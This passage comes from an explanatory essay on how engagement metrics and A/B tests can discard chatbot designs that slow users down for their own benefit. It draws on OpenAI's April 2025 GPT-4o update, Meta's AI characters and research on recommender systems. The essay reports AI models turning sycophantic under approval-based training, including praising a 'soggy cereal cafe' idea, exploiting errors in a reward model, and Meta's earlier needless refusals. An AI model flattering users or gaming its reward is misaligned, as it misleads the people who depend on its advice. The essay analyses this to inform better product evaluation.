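Whether that is a mistake depends on what the decisions are worth. With the same values as before (25 pence for a minute of the user's time and £100 for the wrong contract), 12 seconds cost each user 5 pence. Two people in every 100 avoid the wrong contract, which is worth £2 per user on average, so the box is worth £1.95 per user. One person in 100 fails to come back, and that person would have to lose £195 as a result before the box did more harm than good. (This assumes that people accept right recommendations as often as before. If the box also talks two people in every 100 out of the cheaper contract,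 the benefit is gone.)

### Why the dashboard misses the benefit

Everyone who uses the box spends the 12 seconds immediately. Of the 50,000 people, 1,000 benefit, and they do so a year later, when the price of the other contract would have gone up. Someone who rates the chatbot just after reading its recommendation has therefore spent the 12 seconds but has not yet benefited.

Those 1,000 people may never find out that the box helped them, because they know only that they compared two contracts and picked one, not that they would have chosen differently without it. The 4,000 people who still accept a wrong recommendation don't yet know about their mistake, so they may well give a thumbs-up. Nam and colleagues note that their own method has the same limit, because a developer can be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

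The ratings come from very few people. In the Google study, developers rated about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. The rate can be much higher. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of a research chatbot's users gave at least one rating, and 19% of conversations contained one. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users liked between 3.4% and 4% of two research models' turns.

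When few people rate, a small group can change the result. In the invented test, 800 people give the ordinary version a thumbs-up and 200 give it a thumbs-down. Suppose the box annoys 53 more people enough to press thumbs-down, and no one else's rating changes. The thumbs-up rate falls from 80% to 76% (800 out of 1,053) because of about one user in 1,000.

The test also ends too early. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, and cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. The invented test ends 51 weeks before the first price rise. Its 1-point fall in return visits amounts to 500 people, while the box saves 1,000 people from a wrong contract. If half of those 1,000 would have stopped using the chatbot after discovering the higher bill, the effects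 would eventually cancel out. But a person who sees a higher bill after a year may blame the phone company or have forgotten about the chatbot.

A team should not count on such a recovery. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that a metric rarely changes direction in the long run. They cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. Reversals are more common for changes to content quality, and a slowing design may resemble these because it also gives up something immediate for a later benefit. Nobody in the workshop seems to have tested that comparison.

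An effect on return visits can also keep growing. According to the workshop's participants, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its final effect on daily use. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, only about 15% of it appears in the first week. A 1-point fall in return visits could therefore be the start of a larger loss, or it could reflect an irritation that wears off as people get used to the box. Even if return visits never recover, people may still be choosing better contracts.

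An improvement in decisions can be easier to detect statistically than a fall in return. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in return from 50% to 49%, the team needs about 39,000 people per version. For the same chance of detecting the fall in wrong acceptances from 10% to 8%, it needs about 3,200. The team misses this larger effect because its logs don't record which contract was cheaper, and adding users to the test won't fix that.

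### What repeated selection does to friction

Discarding one useful box is a small loss, but large companies make thousands of such decisions a year. A simple model gives an idea of the cumulative result. Suppose that every proposed change has a true effect on the metric and a true effect on the outcome. Across all proposals, the two effects are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relationship between them is linear), with mean zero and correlation r. The team measures the metric perfectly and ships every change that raises it.

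Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, calls normal effects with a mean of zero a "workhorse model" in research on A/B tests. It is convenient because it gives a short formula. If a change raises the metric by m standard deviations, it moves the outcome by r × m standard deviations on average. The mean of the positive half of a standard bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The expected change in the outcome per shipped change is therefore

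0.8 × r standard deviations.

If r is 0.5 across all changes, shipped changes improve the outcome by an average of 0.4 standard deviations. But changes that add friction might be a small group with their own correlation of −0.3, because the steps that make people think hardest also annoy them most. In that case, the friction changes that ship make the outcome worse by an average of 0.24 standard deviations.

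If a company tests 200 changes and 20 of them add friction, half of each group will raise the metric and ship. If the effects add up, the 100 shipped changes improve the outcome by a total of 100 × 0.4 = 40 standard deviations. That total includes a loss of 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 from the ten friction changes. The product gets much better, so the team has good reason to trust its metric. For friction changes, however, choosing at random would work better than using the metric, because a random choice has an expected effect of zero.

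The same model gives the chance that effective friction survives. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, derive the probability that two such effects are both positive. Doubling it gives the probability that they have the same sign:

P(same sign) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The metric and the outcome move in the same direction two times in three when r = 0.5, but only 40% of the time when r = −0.3. About ten of the 20 friction changes improve the outcome. The company ships four of those, along with six of the ten that make the outcome worse.

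The more a friction change improves the outcome, the less likely it is to ship. A change that improves the outcome by one standard deviation has a 38% chance of raising the metric, while one that improves it by three standard deviations has a 17% chance.

The four survivors keep passing if their effects on the metric stay the same, because those effects are positive. If the product changes so much between rounds that each test is effectively independent of the last, only 0.4³, or about 6%, of effective friction passes three rounds. In either case, a design like the invented question box, which helps people but lowers the metric, fails the first test.

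The result depends heavily on the correlation of −0.3, which is invented. Sigerson and colleagues report that participants generally agreed that an early measure predicts long-term effects well only among experiments of the same class, and that a rule learned from notifications could be badly misleading for ranking. This gives some support for using a separate correlation for friction, but it doesn't show that the correlation is negative. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing −0.3 from zero, a company would need about 85 friction experiments in which it had also measured the outcome accurately, and few companies are likely to have that many.

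The correlation of 0.5 for all changes may be too high. Across 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google, Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated correlations between 0.03 and 0.30 for the short-term measures they considered. Those figures include the effect of measurement noise, which the simple model leaves out. Noise divides the correlation by √(1 + N/V), where N is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the true effects on the metric. If N and V are equal, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.35 and one of −0.3 becomes −0.21. Noise therefore makes selection less useful overall, but also less harmful to friction.

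A team that looks for a better metric among those it already collects faces a trade-off. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes how a metric that responds more quickly to a change usually predicts the long-term goal less well. Message counts respond quickly. Return visits may be closer to the company's long-term goal, but Chou notes that most product changes affect retention too little to detect without a very large experiment.

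The assumption that effects average zero seems reasonable for ordinary changes, since the average effect on each measure in the Google data was at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The assumption is doubtful for friction, because an extra step probably lowers most satisfaction metrics on average. If the mean effect of friction on a metric is −0.5 standard deviations, only 31% of friction changes will raise the metric, compared with half in the model.

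The relationship may also not be a straight line. A five-second question might improve both the rating and the decision while a two-minute questionnaire makes both worse, and then no single correlation would describe friction. The exact bell curve probably matters less, since Chou's main conclusions held when he simulated a related problem using distributions with more extreme effects.

Finally, companies don't have to ship every change that improves the metric and discard every change that worsens it. The platform experts in the workshop agreed that estimated effects are only one of several inputs to a launch decision. If the company in the model could judge its 20 friction changes by their outcomes, it would ship the ten that help and gain about 8 standard deviations, whereas choosing by the metric lost it 2.4. The difference of 10.4 is about a quarter of the total gain from all 100 shipped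 changes.

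## What AI companies' own tests have favoured

When companies repeatedly select designs using product metrics, whether they remove friction that improves users' decisions depends on which designs score well in practice. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published evidence about their own products. OpenAI's evidence concerns a ChatGPT update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

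### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company revised GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. During the last stage of training, several reward signals scored the model's replies on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

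The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations tested maths, coding, chat and personality on stored tasks.
- Experienced model designers talked to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- A small A/B test compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

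The April update changed how ChatGPT used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was probably not the first use of such ratings in training, since an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

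An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone asks about a weak business idea, and the model can write a frank reply or a flattering one. The frank reply scores one point more on the primary signal, and the flattering reply scores two points more on predicted thumbs-up. If the thumbs-up signal has a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

2w > 1 − w, which means w > 1/3.

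When a change raises w from 0 to 0.2, the frank reply still ranks above the flattering one, so an engineer who tests that change alone sees no problem. A second change of the same size would also pass if tested alone. Together, the two changes raise w to 0.4, and the flattering reply ranks higher.

The offline evaluations of OpenAI's April update generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

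The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to stopping this update. Ratings were used both to train the model and to evaluate it in the test, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well whether or not its advice had improved. Preferences and usage could in principle have counted against the update, but flattery can raise those too.

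In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later post, it promised that hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testers more influence and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. These changes allow people to stop a launch despite good metrics, but OpenAI did not promise to let them ship a change despite bad ones. A question box that helps people but scores badly would need such a rule.

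### What the New York Times reported

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail about the same update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

OpenAI staff called the April version HH. Four unnamed employees said that users in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. An unnamed member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH had felt off to the team, and three employees described a Slack channel that the team created to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI also reported favourable A/B results and uneasy testers, but it referred only to "usage patterns", so the claim that users were more likely to return daily comes only from the four employees.

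Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, spoke on the record about how OpenAI came to track return visits. In early 2023, he said, it hired an audience measurement company to count how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research than about how many people used it. According to the article, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important yardstick by April 2025. (A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI watches return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.)

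After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was also sycophantic, but going back further would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. An unwanted habit can therefore remain because it came in the same release as a valuable improvement. A release that makes ChatGPT better at coding could also remove a useful habit, such as asking what the user needs.

Users quickly noticed HH's faults because flattery is easy to see. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Users are unlikely to protest in the same way if a company removes a question box, because few would know what they had lost.

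### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta's AI characters are largely for entertainment and companionship, so engagement is closer to their purpose than it is for a chatbot that compares phone contracts. Nie and colleagues state that they optimise for engagement.

In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch raised both the breadth and depth of engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Factors other than the characters' manner also contributed. For example, letting them draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

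Version 12 was the exception. It left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before that test, Meta had used a reward model trained on preferences to compare the new version's replies with the old one's. The new replies scored higher 70.7% of the time on prompts from ordinary users, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. The characters were also using far more emojis. Meta responded by keeping such win rates below 65%. This limit helps the reward model keep predicting engagement, but it doesn't check whether more engagement is good for the user.

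Besides continuation within ten minutes, the team tried to predict four other signals from users: a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only continuation and thumbs-up, which they used to help select training examples. For each prompt, the system can collect candidate replies from several models or from repeated attempts by one model, and it keeps the highest-scoring reply if the score passes a threshold. Nie and colleagues decided against training the characters directly to raise these signals, partly because a model rewarded for getting a thumbs-up would learn to flatter. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when a character was thanking them or wishing them good night.

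Another reason is that users often saved their thumbs-up for the final, concrete answer rather than giving it to an early clarifying question, which is a form of friction. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

In the phone contract example, 2% of users might give a thumbs-up to an immediate recommendation, and only 0.5% to a question about how much data they use. The question would lead to a better recommendation, which 3% of users might give a thumbs-up. A system that compares possible first replies would still pick the immediate recommendation, although users would end up happier if the chatbot asked first. Using the thumbs-up signal only to select examples limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

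Meta's revisions also reduced unhelpful friction. Needless refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% of replies to ordinary users' prompts, and preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18% on a separate set of prompts. The company monitored both faults separately, so these improvements were not simply a by-product of pursuing engagement. However, an AI model judged the tone, and it might not always distinguish a lecture from a useful warning, such as one to check the price after the first year.

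### Choosing which versions get a test

An A/B test takes a week and a share of the traffic, so Meta can't run one for every idea. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a system that predicts the result for one of the company's AI assistants before any user sees the new version. It works as follows:

1. The team takes logged conversations and records whether the user started another session within six hours of the last one ending. A model learns to predict this from the conversation and the assistant's reply.
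2. The new version and the current one each answer the same 4,832 prompts, and the model scores their replies.
3. A formula fitted to earlier experiments converts the difference in scores into a predicted effect on engagement over seven days. It also uses three other pieces of information, one of which is whether the new version belongs to a more or less capable tier of models.

Li and colleagues assembled 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The most demanding test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the team had finalised the formula. The system predicted a clear effect in 75 of them. The A/B tests confirmed 58 of these predictions and found no clear effect in the other 17, so the system never predicted a rise where engagement clearly fell, or the reverse. The A/B tests found 68 clear effects in total, of which the system missed 10.

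The six-hour score did much worse on its own than as part of the full formula. It pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, always when the two versions came from different capability tiers. This may be because a more capable assistant settles a question sooner, which gives people less reason to return the same afternoon but more reason to use it again that week. The published comparisons can't confirm this, but they show that how soon people return can be a poor guide even to engagement over a week.

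Meta uses the predictions to choose which saved versions of a model in training to A/B test and which system prompts (standing instructions) to put forward. Both choices usually involve models of the same tier, where the full formula was not clearly better than the six-hour score. Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not user welfare, and that the label is the same whether someone returns because the assistant helped or because it didn't. They say they never use the prediction as a launch criterion.

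A prediction can still affect what launches by affecting what the company tests. Suppose a team has ten candidate system prompts but can test only two. One prompt tells the chatbot to ask about data use before it recommends a contract. People who choose well have little reason to come back within six hours, so this prompt may rank seventh and never reach users. The company then learns nothing about its effect on engagement or on people's choices, and later versions of the predictor are trained without an example of this kind. Li and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend having a person review low-ranked candidates instead of rejecting them automatically.

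Evaluating more of each conversation might favour clarifying questions. In one set of experiments, the team had a simulated user continue each conversation for three more turns. Agreement with the A/B tests rose from 68% to 82% on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed effects. In a larger set, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Neither the system nor a side-by-side comparison can detect a question box, so a team with one would need another reason to ask for an A/B test.

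### What people reward in advice

The evidence from OpenAI and Meta shows what happened to products but does little to explain why people reward agreeable replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, tests this in three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also reports that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

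The October 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* describes two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which an online community had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the community, and answered questions as if they were that person. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

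The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Read about someone else's conflict | Discussed their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. The experiments measured what people believed and intended straight after one conversation, not whether they later returned to the AI or apologised to anyone. Most personal conflicts also have no correct answer, and in the live experiment the researchers had only the participant's side of the story.

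The margins of error allow a rough estimate of how large an A/B test would need to be to detect these effects. In the live experiment, rated quality rose by about a third of a standard deviation, so a team would have an 80% chance of detecting the gain with 150 ratings per version. Willingness to repair fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the team would need about 240 people per version for the same chance of detecting the fall. A large AI company could easily detect either effect, but it would find the fall in willingness only if it asked people about their conflict as well as about the reply.

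The less sycophantic chatbot was more likely to mention the other person and that person's point of view. This resembles an older cognitive forcing technique that requires a doctor to consider an alternative diagnosis. The researchers suggest that this might explain the difference in willingness to repair, but they looked for it only after the fact. The chatbots also differed in whether they told users they were right, which is probably enough to change a rating.

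Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to potentially distorting conversations. It also analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, regardless of whether anyone had rated them. The most common severe problem was a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. When Claude passed moral judgment on people in a user's life, the user had nearly always asked for a verdict and rarely disputed it. High ratings in such cases may simply mean that people got what they asked for, and the researchers say some users may have a lasting wish to defer to the AI.

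The researchers also could not determine why the share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. The new models may have contributed, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more. The researchers could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, and many people who had acted on false beliefs still held them.

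Anthropic's preference model was more neutral than users' ratings, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential to take over the user's judgment.

Serious problems that occur in one conversation in 1,000 barely change average ratings. If a new version of a chatbot lowered the thumbs-up rate in those conversations from 90% to 50% and changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall by 0.04 percentage points. If the overall rate were 80%, a company would need about 16 million ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

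A forcing design that appears only when a decision is risky would be unlikely to fail an ordinary A/B test, because the average rating would barely move even if users disliked the design every time they saw it. Its benefits would be just as hard to see, so a team would have to examine the risky conversations separately to find them.

### Forcing designs under competition

These cases show that companies have trained models on approval and selected them for engagement, and that people often prefer replies that agree with them. None of the cases is a test of a forcing design, so they don't show that people would reject a question box.

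Frankness can annoy people by criticising them, while friction can annoy them by taking up their time. A frank chatbot might tell someone that they treated a friend badly, which hurts but takes no longer to read than praise. In the live experiment on personal conflicts, conversations with both chatbots lasted eight rounds. A question box takes time but doesn't have to contradict anyone. Someone who correctly writes down which contract is cheaper may even be pleased when the chatbot then agrees.

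Meta's finding about clarifying questions comes closest to evidence about friction, because a clarifying question delays the answer for the user's benefit. But Nie and colleagues found the bias in a small study of models that predict ratings, and did not compare real users who got more clarifying questions with those who got fewer.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, its next default model, knowing that it would flatter people less. The model also pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts found it safer than GPT-4o, but some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI kept the new model, later let customers choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly", and began to suggest breaks in long sessions.

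In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI lost any users because GPT-5 was less agreeable. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and its rivals were changing too. More daily use also doesn't necessarily mean that people are better off. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with MIT researchers on 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

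Still, even a small loss makes a target of this kind harder to meet. In the invented test, the question box lowered return visits from 50% to 49%, a relative fall of 2%. If daily use fell by the same proportion, a team with a 5% growth target would need about 7% growth from everything else it did. Showing the box only in the one comparison in 20 where the chatbot was least sure of its answer might reduce the loss to about 0.1%. A product manager would find that much easier to accept, provided the chatbot could tell which comparisons it was likely to get wrong.

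## What search and recommendation experiments show about engagement and value

Search engines and social networks ran A/B tests long before chatbots had many users, and some of those tests lasted months or years. They are the best available evidence on whether a product that scores well at first but serves people badly eventually loses users. In some tests, a product scored better because it made people do extra work that didn't benefit them.

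### A search engine that got worse and scored better

In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues, then at Microsoft, described an experiment in which a bug made Bing's search results worse. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People searched again because their first attempt had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked relevant by comparison.

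Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, revenue per search and Bing's share of all web searches. The bug greatly improved short-term measures of both. Kohavi and colleagues argue that the gains would not have lasted, just as a shop that raises its prices can earn more for a while but gradually loses customers to competitors.

To find a better criterion, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

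queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is not a useful metric in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people get each version. Queries per session should fall when people find what they want sooner, but they also fall when people give up, so a team has to check that people completed their task. Sessions per user should rise, assuming satisfied people come back more often, and Bing made this metric a key component of its criterion for evaluating experiments.

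As an invented example, suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and a bug changes this to 9.8 sessions with 2.3 queries each. Total queries rise from 20 to about 22.5, or 13%, although people come back 2% less often. A team would want to keep the bug if it judged the test by total queries, but would stop the test if it judged by sessions per user.

Sessions per user can mislead too. Someone who gives up and tries again after 31 minutes starts a new session, which looks like a sign of satisfaction. Kohavi and colleagues would rather count tasks than sessions but had no good way to identify tasks.

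The bug added friction without helping people, so engagement metrics can rise when friction is harmful, as well as fall when it is effective. Sessions per user would be a weaker guide for the phone-contract chatbot than for Bing, since people search the web far more often than they choose a contract.

Slowing people down can also distort click counts. Kohavi and colleagues describe a site where extra code ran whenever someone clicked on a search result, which made the site slightly slower but increased recorded clicks. Many sites lose some clicks because the browser leaves the page before the tracking software records them, so a short delay can raise the count even if people behave the same way. A team that adds a pause to its product should check for this before interpreting any change in clicks.

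### How Google measured learned behaviour

The Bing bug doesn't show whether customers would have left. Google found a way to measure such delayed reactions to the ads on its search pages. Showing more ads brings more clicks immediately, but people may gradually learn to look at ads less if the ads aren't worth their attention, or more if they are.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running a longer A/B test doesn't reveal this learning. After three months, the group with more ads both sees more ads today and has become used to seeing more ads. The effect of today's ads is often much larger than the effect of learning, and it shifts with the season and with other changes to the system. Even a small shift can hide what people have learned. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with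 a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

They solved this by giving both groups the same version after the three months. Any difference in how often the two groups click must then come from what they experienced earlier. The drawback is that nobody sees a result until the end.

To follow the learning as it happens, they added another group that gets the ad-heavy version for only one day at a time. Each day the system draws new members from a large pool of people (strictly, cookies, which identify browsers) who nearly always get the ordinary version. The long-term group and the one-day group see the same number of ads on any given day, but only the long-term group is used to seeing that many.

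An invented example shows how the comparison works:

| Group | Clicks on ads per 100 searches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 10 |
| Ad-heavy version, for one day | 12 |
| Ad-heavy version, after three months | 11 |

The immediate effect is 12 − 10 = 2 extra clicks, and the learned effect is 11 − 12 = −1. A one-week test would show a gain of nearly two clicks, but about half of that gain would later disappear.

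Across ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. These learned effects were strong on smartphones. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

In this case, the short test favoured something that wasted people's time, and the long test corrected the mistake. A team with a question box can't assume that a long test will also correct a short test that wrongly counts against the box. Google could predict the long-term effects of many changes to its ads, but Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the user interface much harder to model. The team can still run the same kind of experiment, comparing people who have had the box for three months with people who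 have had it for a day. If the three-month group types "the first one" more often, they have probably stopped thinking about the question.

### Notifications and low-quality content

Meta (2022) reports sending substantially fewer Instagram notifications with no decline in engagement. Its system estimates how much extra activity each notification would cause, and Meta sent only those likely to increase activity. A system that only predicts clicks favours people who click often, many of whom would have opened the app anyway.

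Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that sending a more varied mix of notifications reduced their number and raised engagement rates. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more clicks. If 100 notifications bring 10 clicks and a better selection of 60 brings 9, the click rate rises from 10% to 15% while the number of clicks falls.

These results suggest that some of the notifications were useless even by Meta's own metrics, which is an easier case than a design that helps people but reduces visits. Neither result is a short-term loss that became a long-term gain. Clearer examples of that reversal come from changes to content quality. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected several in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with 18 participants, most of them from large platforms.

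| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube gave a lower rank to videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users | Activity was up by most measures after one month (views of posts rose about 0.4%) | Activity was lower overall after two years |
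| YouTube began to optimise for watch time as well as clicks | Clicks fell | Retention rose |

Few details are available because the evidence comes from internal documents, books and company statements. The Facebook result is still striking because even a one-month test, longer than most, would have supported removing the quality rules.

### The case for trusting people's choices

These reversals support a serious defence of engagement metrics. A person choosing a phone contract knows things that the team doesn't, such as how busy they are today and how much they mind paying a little extra. If they close the window when the question box appears, perhaps the box isn't worth it to them, even if it improves accuracy in a laboratory. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it treats what people choose as evidence of what they want. On this view, a company that keeps giving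 bad advice will eventually lose its customers, so the team needs to run a longer test rather than change the metric.

Experiments on social networks give this view some support. Several platforms have kept a random group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, while everyone else gets posts ranked mainly by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological groups spend substantially less time on the platform and return less often. In a 2020 experiment, a chronological feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People in a long-running chronological group on Twitter saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The gap lasts, though it ought to close if engagement ranking attracted people only with tricks that they soon saw through.

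In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ranked feeds used quality rules as well as predicted engagement, so predicted engagement may not explain the difference.

### When impulse and judgment conflict

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to answer the argument from revealed preference. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, although the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away.

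The model divides each person into an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item if the current one appeals to it, and a reflective side, which decides whether to visit and whether to stay when impulse isn't in control. The reflective side's interests count as the person's real interests. Four quantities describe a feed of short videos, for example:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective side while the person still has something to gain.
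- W is what the person could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the person still has something to gain from another.
- p is the probability that a video triggers the impulse to watch one more.

People get something out of 1/(1 − q) videos on average. After that, impulse keeps them watching for another p/(1 − p) videos, which cost them W each and give them nothing. The expected length and value of a session are therefore

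length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, the person stays away. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the person wants two videos and gains 2 from each, so a session is worth 4 if impulse plays no part. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the videos harder to resist.

| Strength of impulse (p) | Videos watched | Value to the person |
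|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length would set p to 0.8, where people watch three times as many videos as they want and get no net value from the visit. An A/B test that measures only session length can't detect the problem, because raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from two videos to three, and so does improving the content enough to raise q from 0.5 to two-thirds. The higher p lowers the value of a session from 4 to 3, while the better content raises it from 4 to 6.

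Retention also may not fall when a product gets worse. In the model, people leave only when using the product becomes worse for them than not using it at all. Until then, a platform can take away almost all of the benefit without losing anyone like the person in the table.

Real users differ, so some leave earlier than others, and the team can learn from these departures. Suppose that half of the users value their time twice as highly, with W = 2. They stay away once p rises above 0.5. At p = 0.6, the other half watch 3.5 videos each. Viewing per active user has risen by 75%, but the number of users has halved, so total viewing has fallen by an eighth. A team that looks only at active users would think it had succeeded.

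The model also applies to friction. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item that has little value, exerts little pull on impulse, and rarely satisfies what the person came for. Suppose one item in ten is a break that has no value, exerts no pull, and never satisfies the person. The quantities for the feed are then weighted averages of those for videos and breaks. If the videos have p = 0.75, the breaks shorten the session from 5 items to 4.3 and raise its value from 1 to 1.7. If the videos have p = 0, the breaks lengthen the session from 2 items to 2.2, because a break counts as an item, and lower its value from 4 to 3.8. A team that judged the breaks by the number of items viewed would make the wrong decision in both cases.

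Engagement can rise while value falls, even if people never act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Suppose a short tutorial takes two videos, with v = 3 for each, and a padded one takes five, with v = 1.5 for each. After subtracting W = 1 per video, the short tutorial is worth 4 and the padded one only 2.5, but the padded one produces more viewing. This is closer to the Bing bug, and to a chatbot that takes six messages to compare two contracts when two would do.

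In the model, a platform that maximises session length also gives people nearly as much value as it can if no item has much pull and all items are worth about the same. For instance, if p is never above 0.05, every item's value is within 0.05 of 3, and the best available session lasts about two videos, people lose at most about 0.4 out of a possible 4. But a platform can't tell from session length whether its content meets these conditions.

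### What people said about their Twitter feeds

The model shows what would happen if impulse and judgment conflicted, but not how often they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this conflict on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 people recruited in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then read these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

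| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Tweets expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Political tweets expressed anger | +0.75 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |

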